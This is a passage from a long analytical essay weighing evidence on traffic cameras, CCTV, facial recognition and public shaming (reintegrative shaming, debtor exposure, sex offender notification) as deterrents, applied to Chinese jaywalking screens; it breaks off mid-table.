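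They also checked whether drivers had shifted their worst driving to unwatched roads. Accidents between 100 and 300 meters from the new cameras did not change significantly, and accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists did not increase. But the researchers could only count accidents, so they would have missed drivers who sped up after the intersection without crashing. According to *Geographic determinants of goods vehicle speeding in British cities*, any effect of cameras on speeding is probably "hyperlocal" and does not consistently reach adjoining stretches of road. That conclusion rests on correlations, and ticketed drivers in Říčany did slow down elsewhere, so how far the effect extends may depend on the city.

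### When compliance doesn't make a road safer

Red-light cameras in Houston, Texas, produced a less welcome result. The city had cameras at 66 intersections when voters narrowly banned them in November 2010, against the wishes of the police and the mayor's office, and it switched them off at once. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) used twelve years of accident records to compare these intersections with similar ones that had never had a camera.

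After the switch-off, collisions between vehicles crossing each other's paths rose by 26 percent, while all other collisions fell by 18 percent. Because the other collisions were about twice as common, the total barely changed. The number of accidents with injuries did not change significantly either.

A driver who sees the light turn yellow may be too close to stop comfortably and too far away to get through before red. Many drivers in that position keep going, but a camera makes more of them brake hard to avoid a fine, and the car behind may run into them.

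The cameras did make drivers obey. In other places that Gallagher and Fisher cite, red-light running fell by 67 percent in the eight months after cameras went in, and returned to about its old level within a year of their removal. A city that judged its cameras only by compliance would have called them a success. Houston's null result concerns safety, the purpose of the rule, and does not show that detection failed to change behavior.

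Houston also shows that the number of penalties can mislead. Tickets at the camera intersections fell by 99.9 percent in the year after the cameras were switched off, even though drivers probably ran more red lights. The 94 percent fall in tickets in New York, which was presented as proof that the cameras there worked, is therefore not enough to show that they did.

Studies of Houston's cameras disagree. Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, found that collisions fell by almost 30 percent at intersections with a single camera. But they measured what happened when the cameras went in, and cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many accidents. If an intersection that averages ten accidents a year gets a camera after a year with sixteen, accidents will probably drop back to about ten anyway, through regression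 to the mean, and the camera will be credited with preventing six. Gallagher and Fisher point out that accidents at Houston's camera intersections had already been falling for three years before the cameras started.

The referendum removed every camera at once, regardless of conditions at each intersection, so I would trust the estimate from the switch-off more. Selective placement is also a concern to some extent in New York, where the law requires cameras to go where speed and crash records suggest they will help most. It is less of a concern for the night and weekend results. Gallagher thinks red-light cameras could still help at intersections where crossing collisions stay frequent year after year (Morel, 2020, *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*).

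### Empty boxes in Hsinchu

In a small study of four intersections in Hsinchu, Taiwan, red-light violations were still well below their earlier level two months after cameras were activated. Wu and Chiu (吳 and 邱, 2005) filmed drivers from places where they were unlikely to notice, before the new cameras were activated, about two weeks afterwards and again after two months. Their abstract reports that the system no longer had a significant effect on violations after two months, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the effect faded. In their data, this means only that violations did not fall significantly further between the second and third recordings.

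Two of the four boxes contained no camera. The table shows the approximate fall in red-light running at each intersection, calculated from Wu and Chiu's odds ratios.

| Intersection | Camera in the box? | Fall after two weeks | Fall after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangfu Road, section 1 | Yes | 59% | 56% |
| Jingguo Road | Yes | 74% | 75% |
| Guangfu Road, section 2 | No | 28% | 35% |
| Jingguan Avenue | No | 84% | 87% |

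The largest and smallest effects were both at intersections with empty boxes, and the average effect of the empty boxes did not differ significantly from that of the real ones. Four intersections are too few to rule out a difference, and there were no intersections without boxes for comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, since drivers presumably could not tell which boxes were empty. The cameras also seemed to work less well on weekends and holidays. Wu and Chiu suspect that more drivers on those days came from elsewhere and did not know about the cameras.

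Two months is a short time for people to notice that nobody gets fined at a particular junction, and the empty threat might have stopped working later, as the drunk-driving crackdown did. New York and the Chinese city kept punishing violations, and the effect lasted in both places.

### Cameras against crime

Unlike a traffic camera, an ordinary street camera only records. Someone has to be watching, or search the footage later and recognize the offender, so we should expect it to affect behavior less.

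The largest review of closed-circuit television (CCTV), by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas in 2019, combined 76 studies and found that cameras reduced crime by 13 percent on average, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. Sweden's national crime prevention council commissioned the review. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, where a camera can cover most of the space and the typical crime, stealing from or damaging a vehicle, takes planning. Cameras worked better when staff actively watched them and when other measures accompanied them, so it is harder to tell how much of the 13 percent reduction came from the cameras alone.

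The review found little sign that crime moved elsewhere. According to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which collects research for police, 6 of the 50 studies that looked for displacement found it, and 15 found that nearby areas also benefited.

*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) uses the near-random placement of new cameras in Medellín, Colombia, to better isolate cause and effect. It reports that crimes and arrests both fell, with no displacement to surrounding streets. The city had not added staff to watch the footage, and prosecutors could not use it. As with Hsinchu's empty boxes, the cameras seem to have worked because people thought they might get caught.

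*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime might buy more cameras, which would make cameras look useless. To avoid this problem, the study used the fact that cities near a camera manufacturer tended to install more cameras. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. The method assumes that a nearby manufacturer affects crime only through cameras, which is debatable because such cities may also differ in wealth or growth.

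### Live facial recognition in Croydon

Facial recognition removes one obstacle, the work of identifying people on camera. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people that the police drew up for each operation, and officers on the street stopped anyone it matched. The system found people the police already wanted and did not detect new violations.

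The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert from 24 operations that scanned more than 470,000 faces. It also reports that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier.

The arrests are a direct result of the system, or at least of the system and the officers together. The fall in crime is a different kind of claim. A before-and-after comparison can show that crime fell, but it can't show what would have happened without the cameras, and there are several reasons for caution here:

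- Crime may have fallen elsewhere too. If similar high streets improved by 10 percent, the cameras achieved almost nothing. If crime rose by 5 percent on those streets, they achieved more than the police claim.
- The police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean.
- They had already used facial recognition vans there, so the earlier period may not have been free of the technology.
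- The cameras ran only when officers were present, and visible officers reduce crime on their own.

Using a control area can greatly change the estimated benefit of cameras. Injuries near New York's new cameras fell by only 3 percent between 2021 and 2023, but a comparison with similar roads showed a benefit several times larger. In Houston, a simple comparison exaggerated the benefit.

The timing also raises doubt, because one arrest every 35 minutes, for 173 arrests, means the cameras were on for about 100 hours, or a little over 2 percent of the six months. To reduce crime by a tenth across the whole period, they would have had to affect people during the other 98 percent. Arresting 173 wanted people may have prevented some of them from offending again, which criminologists call incapacitation, and the police say that 61 percent of the offenses behind the arrests took place in Croydon.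 Other people may have stayed away because they did not know when the cameras were on. We can't tell from the published figures whether the drop came from incapacitation, deterrence or chance.

No independent evaluation of the trial appears to have been published. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. If the police installed them in stages and published crime figures for comparable streets still waiting for cameras, researchers could run the same kind of test that was used on New York's speed cameras.

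## When does shaming reform people, and when does it harden them?

Speed cameras change how people drive without exposing anyone, so the case for street screens depends on what exposure adds. In the formula b > p(f + s), exposure is an extra penalty, s, which can only make a violation less attractive. The formula therefore cannot explain why arrests in Milwaukee made unmarried, unemployed people more likely to be violent again. The criminologist John Braithwaite offered an explanation in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), arguing that disapproval can bring offenders back into a community or drive them out of it, and that driving them out leads to more crime.

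### Two ways to shame a bicycle thief

Suppose a teenager steals a neighbor's bicycle. His grandmother tells him it was a rotten thing to do and that she expected better of him. He returns the bicycle and apologizes, and the neighbor accepts the apology. Braithwaite calls this reintegrative shaming. The shaming would be stigmatizing if the neighbors instead put the boy's photograph in a shop window with the word "thief" under it and never took it down, and their children stopped talking to him.

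The boy cares about his grandmother's opinion. Braithwaite writes in *Restorative Justice*, a later summary of his ideas, that shame before people we respect and trust affects us more than shame before police, judges or newspapers. She condemns the theft and not the boy, so he can go on thinking of himself as a decent person who did something bad. Their relationship continues throughout, which gives him a reason to listen and something to lose if he steals again. The episode is also over once the apology is accepted. In the shop window, by contrast, strangers condemn the boy himself, and "thief" becomes the main thing they know about him.

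Braithwaite defines shaming as any expression of disapproval that aims to cause remorse or leads others to condemn the offender. It need not be public or humiliating. He doesn't recommend leniency, because he thinks tolerating crime makes it worse, though less than stigmatizing offenders does. He relied partly on research finding that parents who never confront misconduct and parents who punish harshly both raise more delinquents than parents who confront it and explain why it was wrong.

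Braithwaite gives two reasons why reintegrative shaming should work. It deters people because they don't want to lose relationships they value and, more importantly, it builds a conscience. Braithwaite (1993) points out in *Shame and Modernity* that most of us never consider murder, so the prison sentence isn't what stops us. A pedestrian with a conscience about red lights would also stop where there is no camera, which raising p at the watched crossing can't guarantee.

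Early tests gave the theory partial support. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006) rates a study of nursing home inspections as the best of them. Homes improved most when inspectors disapproved of violations but treated the staff with respect. They did worst when inspectors disapproved without respect, worse even than when inspectors were permissive. In a telephone survey of adults, people who had experienced more stigmatizing shaming thought themselves more likely to offend, but those who had experienced more reintegrative shaming did not think themselves less likely to. The evidence that stigma does harm was therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that reintegration helps.

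### How punishment can backfire

Braithwaite's account of stigma builds on labeling theory, which holds that treating people as criminals can produce more crime. In one version, they come to see themselves as criminals. The sociologist Edwin Lemert argued that they may offend again even without seeing themselves that way, to cope with the problems the label creates or to hit back. People shut out of ordinary jobs and friendships also spend more time with other offenders. Braithwaite imagines a used car dealer whose church, club and relatives all treat him as a crook because of his job. He may stop caring what they think and mix only with other dealers. In some groups that form this way, obeying the law is considered shameful.

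Lawrence Sherman, who ran the patrol experiment with Weisburd, tried to predict when punishment would backfire. His *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) started from evidence that punishment sometimes reduces offending, sometimes increases it and sometimes changes nothing. He called an increase defiance. *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) lists his four conditions for it: the offender thinks the punishment unfair, feels stigmatized by it, has weak ties to society, and refuses to admit any shame. An offender with strong ties who accepts the shame should offend less. Where the conditions are mixed, punishment may make no difference.

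This fits the Milwaukee arrests. In the formula, defiance raises b, because breaking the rule now also offers the satisfaction of hitting back at whoever imposed it. Similarly, one study of corporate crime found that people counted the chance to challenge an unfair law as a benefit of breaking it.

Evidence for the full theory is thin. Bouffard and Piquero tested it on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had had at least one contact with the police, and found promising support. But they counted a man as denying his shame if he said he had feared nothing after that first contact, and a man with understanding parents could equally have said that. The men also described the contact in later interviews, and those with long records may have come to remember the police more negatively.

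### The Canberra experiments

People who receive harsh shaming may differ from other offenders to begin with, so a fair test needs random assignment. Braithwaite, Sherman and the criminologist Heather Strang arranged such a test with the police in Canberra, Australia, from 1995 to 2000. In these Reintegrative Shaming Experiments, they randomly assigned offenders who accepted responsibility to court or to a face-to-face meeting called a restorative justice conference.

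In the conferences described in *Twelve experiments in restorative justice* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2015), a trained police officer brings together the offender, the victim if there is one, and family and friends of both. The officer asks what happened, who was affected and how, and what the offender should do to repair the harm. Conferences have no time limit but usually last one to three hours, and they are often emotional, sometimes with shouting and tears. In the theory's terms, the disapproval comes from discussing the harm and the ties come from the offender's family.

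The group sizes in the table come from CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime programs. The first results come from the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Reintegrative shaming of violence, drink-driving and property crime*.

| Group | Offenders | Reoffending after a conference, compared with court |
|---|---|---|
| Violent offenders under 30 | 110 | 38 fewer offenses a year per 100 offenders |
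| Drink-drivers | 900 | About 4 more a year per 100 offenders |
| Property offenders under 18 | 238 | No clear difference |
| Shoplifters under 18 | 135 | No clear difference |

For the drink-drivers, a US Justice Department abstract of *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* by Sherman, Strang and Woods (2000) reports a fall of 6 offenses per 100 offenders. This is probably a mistake, since CrimeSolutions describes the same report as finding an increase.

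The reduction in offending among violent offenders is large, but only 58 of them were in the conference group. The reduction amounts to about 22 offenses a year across the whole group, and a few prolific offenders could account for much of it.

Some later findings were worse for conferences. *Submission to the Inquiry into Restorative Justice in Youth Settings* (Strang, 2005) reports that young property offenders in Canberra reoffended significantly more after conferences than after court. Aboriginal offenders in that experiment reoffended more than the others. Researchers at first concluded that conferences had made Aboriginal offenders worse, but the group was small and the effect did not persist in the long-term follow-up. Sherman and colleagues also report that conferences either did nothing for offenders with a middling rate of offending or made them worse. In London, conferences increased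 reoffending among people who used both crack and heroin. Researchers can divide offenders in many ways and find subgroup effects by chance, so none of these findings is firm on its own. After 15 years or more, the Canberra conferences had no overall effect on reoffending.

Trials elsewhere have been more favorable. Sherman, Strang and colleagues (2014) examined 519 studies for their Campbell Collaboration review, *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?*, and kept ten randomized trials of conferences between offenders and their victims, covering 1,879 offenders. In Britain, conferences were followed by 27 percent fewer repeat convictions over the next two years. The British conferences supplemented criminal proceedings, whereas the Canberra ones replaced court, so the British trials show more directly what a conference adds to a penalty.

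Conferences may work better for crimes with personal victims. Of the twelve trials that Sherman and colleagues ran in the two countries, ten initially showed less reoffending after conferences, and nine of those ten involved victims who took part. Jaywalking rarely has a victim. *Taking stock of the Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* (Scheuerman and Keith, 2025), which reassesses research using the Canberra data, likewise treats the effect of conferences as dependent on the type of crime and on the offender's gender and other characteristics. The evidence supports using conferences for violent offenders, but not a general claim that reintegrative shaming reduces crime.

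### What the drink-drivers felt

The drink-driving experiment is the most relevant to street screens, because the court group was publicly exposed. In *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* (Tyler, Sherman and colleagues, 2007), drivers who went to court almost always pleaded guilty, lost their license for a time, paid a fine and had their names published in the local newspaper. Drivers who went to a conference avoided all of this if they attended with five supporters, and usually agreed to make amends, for instance by giving to charity.

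According to police records, about 10 percent of the drivers reoffended within two years, and 8 percent in the two years after that. The procedure they went through made no significant difference. If a newspaper listing strongly deterred people, or strongly drove them to reoffend, we might expect to see it here. But the fines and license suspensions that came with the listing could have hidden an effect of the publicity.

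Braithwaite reports that 26 percent of the drivers sent to court felt bitter and angry afterwards, compared with 7 percent of those sent to a conference. Because drivers were assigned at random, the procedures probably caused this difference. The court group did not go on to drink and drive more than the conference group, which is evidence against a simple rule that angry people reoffend. This does not refute Sherman's theory, because many of these drivers may have had the strong ties that he thought would prevent defiance.

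Tyler and colleagues then looked at how each driver had experienced the court or conference. Drivers who felt fairly treated, and drivers who felt reintegrated, were more likely two years later to see the law as legitimate, meaning that it deserved their obedience. Drivers who saw it as more legitimate reoffended less over the next two years. Police rearrested 3.3 percent of the group with the highest regard for the law and 15.6 percent of the group with the lowest. The pattern was similar for court and conference. Fair treatment and reintegration were linked to rearrest only through drivers' later views of the law.

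This part of the study is correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned drivers to conferences but could not randomize whether they felt respected there. A driver who already respected the law may have been more inclined to find the police fair, and would probably have avoided drunk driving anyway. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education and past behavior, but they could not adjust for everything, and they call this approach nonexperimental.

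Even if greater legitimacy does reduce rearrest, conferences would reduce it only slightly this way. They raised the average legitimacy score two years later from 3.98 to 4.21. By the researchers' estimate, that increase would lower a rearrest rate of 8 percent to about 7 percent, a difference that a trial of 900 people would almost certainly miss. This could be why reoffending was related to drivers' feelings but not to whether they were assigned to a conference.

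Harris used interviews with 720 of the drivers to study their emotions. On a four-point scale, conferences scored 2.89 for reintegration and court cases 1.91. Both scored low on stigma, and conferences were not significantly less stigmatizing than court. Drivers who felt reintegrated reported more guilt. Those who felt stigmatized reported more "unresolved shame", a nagging sense that others had judged them unfairly or that the matter was still open. Harris had earlier found that this kind of shame went with anger at other people. Drivers who felt stigmatized also reported more embarrassment, including feelings of humiliation and of being the center of attention. A screen seems likely to produce that kind of embarrassment without the guilt. Causation could also run the other way, since drivers who showed remorse may have been treated more kindly.

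### A street screen against Braithwaite's conditions

Most people who see a Jinan screen are strangers to the person on it. They had no prior respect for the offender to withdraw, and the offender has little reason to care what they think. The police at one stage planned to write to employers, whose opinion matters more, but an employer's power over a worker is not the kind of bond Braithwaite has in mind.

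The screen's first snapshots show the act of crossing on red, but the later display, with the offender's personal details, focuses on the person. Harris measured reintegration by asking drivers whether people had mentioned things they liked about them and whether anyone had said they were forgiven. A jaywalker shown on the screen would have to answer no to both questions.

The display ends when the police replace the picture, but that isn't forgiveness. Jinan's offer of 20 minutes helping officers direct traffic comes closer, because the offender makes some amends and the officer beside them could thank them at the end. China's court blacklist has a clearer ending, since paying the debt usually gets a person removed, but the travel bans may strain family and work relationships in the meantime.

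In Braithwaite's theory, shaming also reforms people only if the audience thinks the act is wrong. Even some supporters at the drink-driving conferences saw no need for remorse, and crossing an empty road on red is much less serious than driving drunk.

Making the screens more effective at shaming would also make them more stigmatizing. Braithwaite argues that people in cities show one side of themselves to colleagues and another to their family or church. A publicized offense reaches all of these groups at once. Showing a face that nobody recognizes causes little shame, but posting a name and photograph on social media can expose the person to shaming from all of them, with no one in charge of ending it.

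I expect shaming for a single offense neither to reform pedestrians nor to harden them, because too few of the viewers matter to them and the offense is too trivial to give them a lasting label. Hardening seems a greater risk for people with few ties who appear repeatedly, and when searchable records can lead to someone losing a job. These are predictions from the theory, since no one tested a screen in Canberra.

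### Could a machine reintegrate people?

A designer might reply that the problem is the screen, not the automation. The system could text the pedestrian privately, offer a short class or a spell of traffic duty, and erase the record once they completed it. This would remove most of what makes a screen stigmatizing. The police could still threaten to expose people who refuse, much as Jinan's first plan did.

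However, removing the stigma would not reintegrate offenders. Like Říčany's mailed tickets, a private text would work through detection rather than shaming, though that may be a good reason to prefer it.

To bring in people who matter to the offender, the system would have to notify relatives or friends. It could perhaps find them in official records, but it could not easily predict whether they would support the offender or beat them. Braithwaite cites a study of homeless children in Toronto and Vancouver, which found that going through the criminal justice system increased offending more among those who had been abused. For a child from an abusive home, a message to the parents could be the worst response.

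A conference also depends on the person running it. Canberra trained hundreds of officers, but the quality of their conferences still varied widely. Sherman and colleagues found that an officer's natural ability did more than experience or practice to make offenders feel fairly treated. Software could ask the three questions, but friends and relatives would still have to attend and answer them.

That would take a lot of time. The drink-driving conferences lasted an hour and a half on average, while court cases took seven minutes. For the 13,939 jaywalkers that one Shenzhen screen displayed in ten months, conferences of that length would take almost 21,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 15 officers, not counting preparation. Five supporters for each offender would add more than 100,000 hours. A city could reserve conferences for people its cameras catch repeatedly. There is some support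 for this, since Sherman and colleagues found the largest reductions among the most frequent offenders. But those offenders had criminal records, and no trial has shown that a conference would stop a habitual jaywalker.

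## Does being exposed add anything to being penalized?

A study can isolate the publicity effect only if people's chance of being caught stays the same while their chance of exposure changes. Much of the field evidence comes from debtors, because a lender or tax office already knows who has not paid. Some of these studies test the threat of exposure and others test exposure itself, and the two can have opposite effects. In the formula b > p(f + s), s is the harm from exposure that people expect before they break the rule. Once friends or neighbors know, exposure is no longer a threat, and the offender may react in ways the formula leaves out.

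### The threat of exposure

*Shaming Microloan Delinquents* reports a randomized trial with loan applicants from 40 villages in rural China. In the main treatment, the application form warned that if borrowers were more than 40 days late with an installment, the lender would consider writing their names on a blackboard outside its village office. The share of borrowers who fell behind dropped by "18.6%" from a baseline of 79.5 percent, and their individual delinquency rate, presumably the share of installments each one paid late, dropped by "5.6%" from 15.2 percent.

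The abstract doesn't make clear whether the reductions it reports are relative or in percentage points. The share of delinquent borrowers fell to 64.7 percent if they are relative and to 60.9 percent if they are percentage points, which is a small difference. The ambiguity matters more for the individual delinquency rate, which fell either to 14.3 percent, a minor improvement, or to 9.6 percent, a drop of more than a third. Under both readings, the warning reduced delinquency, but most borrowers still fell behind at some point.

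Villagers had two reasons to fear being exposed on the blackboard. They rely on one another for help in bad times, and a defaulter might lose that help. A defaulter might also feel ashamed, which the study found to be the larger influence.

Lenders have also threatened to tell people the borrower knows. *The Power of Non-Monetary Incentive* (Brusa, Luo and Fang) describes a trial with 18,000 late borrowers in which such a warning got as many people to pay within 24 hours as waiving the whole late fee. Ordinary reminders and financial penalties did little. In a Chinese text-message experiment described in *Gender Differences in Reactions to Enforcement Mechanisms* (Huang, 2023), women responded most to the prospect of the lender notifying their endorsers, the people who had vouched for them, while men responded most to the threat of a financial penalty. In the villages, however, the blackboard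 seemed to affect men more than women, so it is hard to say in general whether men or women mind exposure more.

Slovenia provides the best test of the threat and the exposure together. In 2012 its government passed a law to publish online the name of every person and company with more than €5,000 of tax debt more than 90 days overdue. The first list came out four months after the announcement. In *Shaming for Tax Enforcement*, Dwenger and Treber (2018) compared taxpayers whose past debts would often have put them on such a list with those whose debts rarely would have.

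During those four months, companies cut their tax debt by 8.5 percent and self-employed people cut theirs by 5 percent. Better detection cannot explain this, because the tax office already knew who owed what. Companies just above the €5,000 threshold also reduced their debts more than companies just below it. A general fear that the tax office was getting tougher would not explain that difference, because it should have affected both groups.

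Publication added much less than the threat of it. The threat brought in about €23 million from companies, compared with about €2.1 million from the list itself. The first list reduced the debts of the companies on it by another 3.2 percent, and the effect soon faded. Ninety-six percent of the debtors on the second list had already been on the first.

Slovenia still had to publish the list, since people would otherwise have stopped believing the threat. Who was left to expose also matters, because most taxpayers who feared exposure and could pay had paid before the first list, and many of the rest did not have the money.

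In *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) wrote to 34,334 people in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin whose names, addresses and tax debts were already on state websites. They told some recipients, chosen at random, that other households in their area would get the letter too, and told others that theirs was the only household that would. Among people who owed less than about $2,300, being told that other households would get the letter raised the share who paid within ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, compared with a typical rate of about 10 percent. It had no effect on people who owed more.

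The researchers think that people will pay only a limited amount to protect their reputation. Someone who would pay up to $1,500 to keep the neighbors' good opinion will pay off a debt of $1,000 but not one of $10,000. Larger debtors may also have been less able to pay, and the researchers could not randomize the size of the debt. A reminder of the financial penalties raised payment by 0.7 points whatever the size of the debt, probably because the penalties grow with the debt. These figures measure the effect of extra visibility on people who had ignored the websites for years, so they are of little use for estimating how many people the websites had already deterred.

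People can also avoid exposure without obeying the rule. California publishes a list of its 500 largest tax debtors. According to a study summarized by APPAM, a US association of policy researchers, early letters had little effect, but after an official notice with a deadline, debtors paid $7,900 to $18,300 more over two years than they otherwise would have. The notice also made debtors 20 percentage points more likely to become ineligible for the list, for instance by filing for bankruptcy or showing financial hardship. California combined the list with the threat of suspending licenses, so not all of the extra payment was due to publicity.

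In a study of property tax in a low-income setting, Manwaring and Regan (2024) found that publicity raised little money and simple reminders worked better. Neighbors did not punish people much for failing to pay. Being known to owe the tax was a disadvantage because it revealed that a person had property, and relatives may expect help from anyone with money. Publicly thanking people who had paid could therefore discourage payment.

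Telling people how many others paid also made them less likely to pay, because they had overestimated the number. A screen full of jaywalkers could have the same effect on people waiting for the green light. Yet Slovenians who had always paid on time kept doing so after the lists came out, and US debtors who learned that their neighbors owed more paid as often as others. The risk of encouraging violations is probably greatest where people don't know how common they are, but pedestrians can see for themselves how many others cross on red.

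### After the exposure

In October 2015, a Chinese online lender began carrying out the threat that Brusa and colleagues tested. Its loans averaged about $250 and went mostly to young people. For three days after a missed payment, it warned borrowers that it would notify people close to them. On the fourth day, its agents began phoning the borrowers' relatives, friends and colleagues to ask them to urge the borrower to pay. The lender had taken their numbers from the borrowers' phone accounts.

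The lender ranked late borrowers by how likely they were to repay and told its agents to start with the most likely, so the borrowers whose contacts got a call were better risks to begin with. The difference in default rates between them and the other borrowers therefore can't be attributed to the calls alone. Among borrowers whose contacts the agents did not reach, 60 percent defaulted. The overall rate was 43 percent, and agents reached a contact for three-quarters of borrowers, so about 37 percent of those borrowers must have defaulted.

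Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Angry Borrowers*, got around this by using the fact that agents had more names than they could call in a day. The last borrower an agent got to and the next one on the list should be nearly alike, and the cutoff between them depended on when the agent went home. The data did not show which agent made which call, so the researchers compared all the borrowers whose contacts nobody reached with those whose contacts got a call after a certain hour, when agents were nearer the bottom of their lists.

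With a cutoff of 4 p.m., the calls raised the default rate by an estimated 5.9 percentage points. With a cutoff of 10 p.m., the two groups were more alike and the estimate rose to 14.3 points, though the sample was smaller. One flaw in the comparison is that the unreached group also included borrowers whose contacts never answered. Those borrowers were probably worse risks, in which case the true harm was larger than these estimates.

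The researchers think that angry borrowers retaliated by refusing to pay, which is similar to the defiance that Sherman described. Several results fit this:

- **Surprise.** The calls raised default by 10.6 points up to August 2016, while few borrowers expected them. Afterwards, when reports of student borrowers' suicides had made the practice notorious, the effect was no longer significant.
- **Other sources of credit.** Default rose by about 33 to 35 points among borrowers with the two best credit ratings, who could most easily borrow elsewhere. Among those with the worst rating, it fell by 28 points.
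- **Gender.** Default rose by 12.8 points among men and by a statistically insignificant 3.4 points among women. Experiments have found that men retaliate more.

Another explanation is that borrowers had been paying to keep their friends from finding out, and once the friends knew, they had nothing left to protect. The researchers reply that the effect should then have been larger among women, who tend to value privacy more, and should have grown after the press coverage. I find this reply reasonable but not decisive, and the researchers accept that both explanations may play a part. Under either explanation, a system that exposes people who did not respond to the threat of exposure is unlikely to change their behavior, and will make some of them harder to influence.

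The lender may still have gained overall if the threat of calls kept enough borrowers from falling behind. Suppose that without the threat 400 borrowers would fall behind and 60 percent of them, or 240, would default. If the calls raise that rate to 65.9 percent, the lender has fewer defaults as long as fewer than about 364 borrowers fall behind, a reduction of 9 percent. If the calls raise the rate by 14.3 points, the higher estimate, the threat would have to prevent 19 percent of late payments. Liao and colleagues could not measure how many it prevented.

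Exposure that lasts for years may have other effects. In the 1990s, US states passed two kinds of law about people convicted of sex offenses. Registration laws work through detection, by requiring offenders to give the police their address and other details. Notification laws also make those details public.

Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, used differences in the timing of these laws across 15 states to estimate the effects of registration and notification separately. They also used the size of each registry to distinguish changes in the behavior of people listed on it from changes in everyone else's. When a registry is empty, a notification law can only affect people who are not on it, so any further change as the registry grows probably comes from the people listed.

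Notification laws reduced reported sex offenses by 1.17 a year for every 10,000 people, or 12.8 percent, apparently by deterring people who were not listed. But each additional listed offender per 10,000 people added 0.082 offenses, so the benefit disappeared at about 14 listed offenders per 10,000 people, and the average registry had 16. Registration without publicity did better, as it was associated with 1.21 fewer offenses per 10,000 people at an average-size registry, although this estimate was only marginally significant.

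Prescott and Rockoff suggest that public listing makes a law-abiding life less attractive, because the listed person loses jobs, friends and places to live. This raises b in the formula, as defiance does, but doesn't require anger.

The deterrent effect on unlisted people is uncertain. When the researchers allowed each state its own trend over time, the effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, although offenses still rose with registry size. They could also count only reported offenses, and victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults. Later reviews give clearer evidence on reoffending. *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) combined 25 years of studies and found no effect on reoffending. *Offenders and SORN Laws* (Agan and Prescott) found "virtually no evidence" that the laws reduce reoffending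 or otherwise make the public safer. So we can be fairly confident that public listing does not reduce reoffending by the people listed, but much less confident that it increases it.

These results are more relevant to permanent, searchable records than to a few minutes on a street screen.

### Why companies may respond differently

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA issued them when the fine was at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications. A workplace fined slightly more than $40,000 is probably much like one fined slightly less, but only the first gets the publicity.

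*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how a press release affects other workplaces. Those workplaces complied substantially better after a release and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

Some of this could be a detection effect, since a press release also reminds nearby managers that inspectors visit and that fines can be large. The same could be true of a street screen. But Johnson finds evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, which suggests that publicity itself had an effect. According to an American Economic Association account, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective.

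The audience probably explains much of the difference between companies and pedestrians. Workers can quit or organize, and customers can shop elsewhere, so a company's s is a loss of money that managers can estimate. Strangers at a crossing have no similar power over a jaywalker. In Slovenia, companies that sold directly to consumers reacted more strongly to the threat of the list, while exporters, which depend less on opinion at home, reacted less.

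A company may also be less likely than a person to retaliate out of anger. But very small Slovenian companies were among those that reacted most, perhaps because everyone knows who is responsible for the debt. In a company with one owner, the owner's embarrassment may matter as much as lost business.

Companies look more responsive than people partly because Johnson studied companies that had not yet been exposed, while Liao and colleagues studied people who had. Some of the difference is therefore between the threat of exposure and exposure itself. Slovenia allows a fairer comparison because both groups faced the same threat. Companies there still reduced their debts more than self-employed people did, by 8.5 percent against 5 percent, but this is a difference of degree.

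### When a screen shows hundreds of faces

Each OSHA press release was a news story about one employer. A street screen can show hundreds of people a day, and how much it hurts to appear there may depend on how many others appear. The legal scholars Alon Harel and Alon Klement argue that exposing more people can deter less. In their model, stigma hurts because other people avoid those who carry it, and avoiding them gets harder as more people are stigmatized. *The Economics of Shame* (2005) applies this argument to shaming penalties, and *The economics of stigma* (2007) applies it to the rate of detection.

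For example, suppose nine in ten people sometimes cross on red, and everyone the cameras catch gets a public mark. An employer who turns away a marked applicant must keep interviewing, at 100 yuan per interview, until an unmarked one turns up. The amount employers would pay to avoid a marked worker is spread evenly from nothing to 500 yuan. An applicant who is turned away loses 1,000 yuan.

If the cameras catch 60 percent of offenders, 54 percent of people are marked. Finding an unmarked applicant then costs 100/0.46 = 217 yuan, which 57 percent of employers are willing to pay. The expected cost of the mark to someone who crosses on red is 0.6 × 0.565 × 1,000 = 339 yuan. The table shows the same calculation for other detection rates.

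| Chance of being caught | Share of people marked | Employers who turn away marked applicants | Expected cost of the mark (yuan) | Unmarked people who also cross on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 78% | 78 | 89% |
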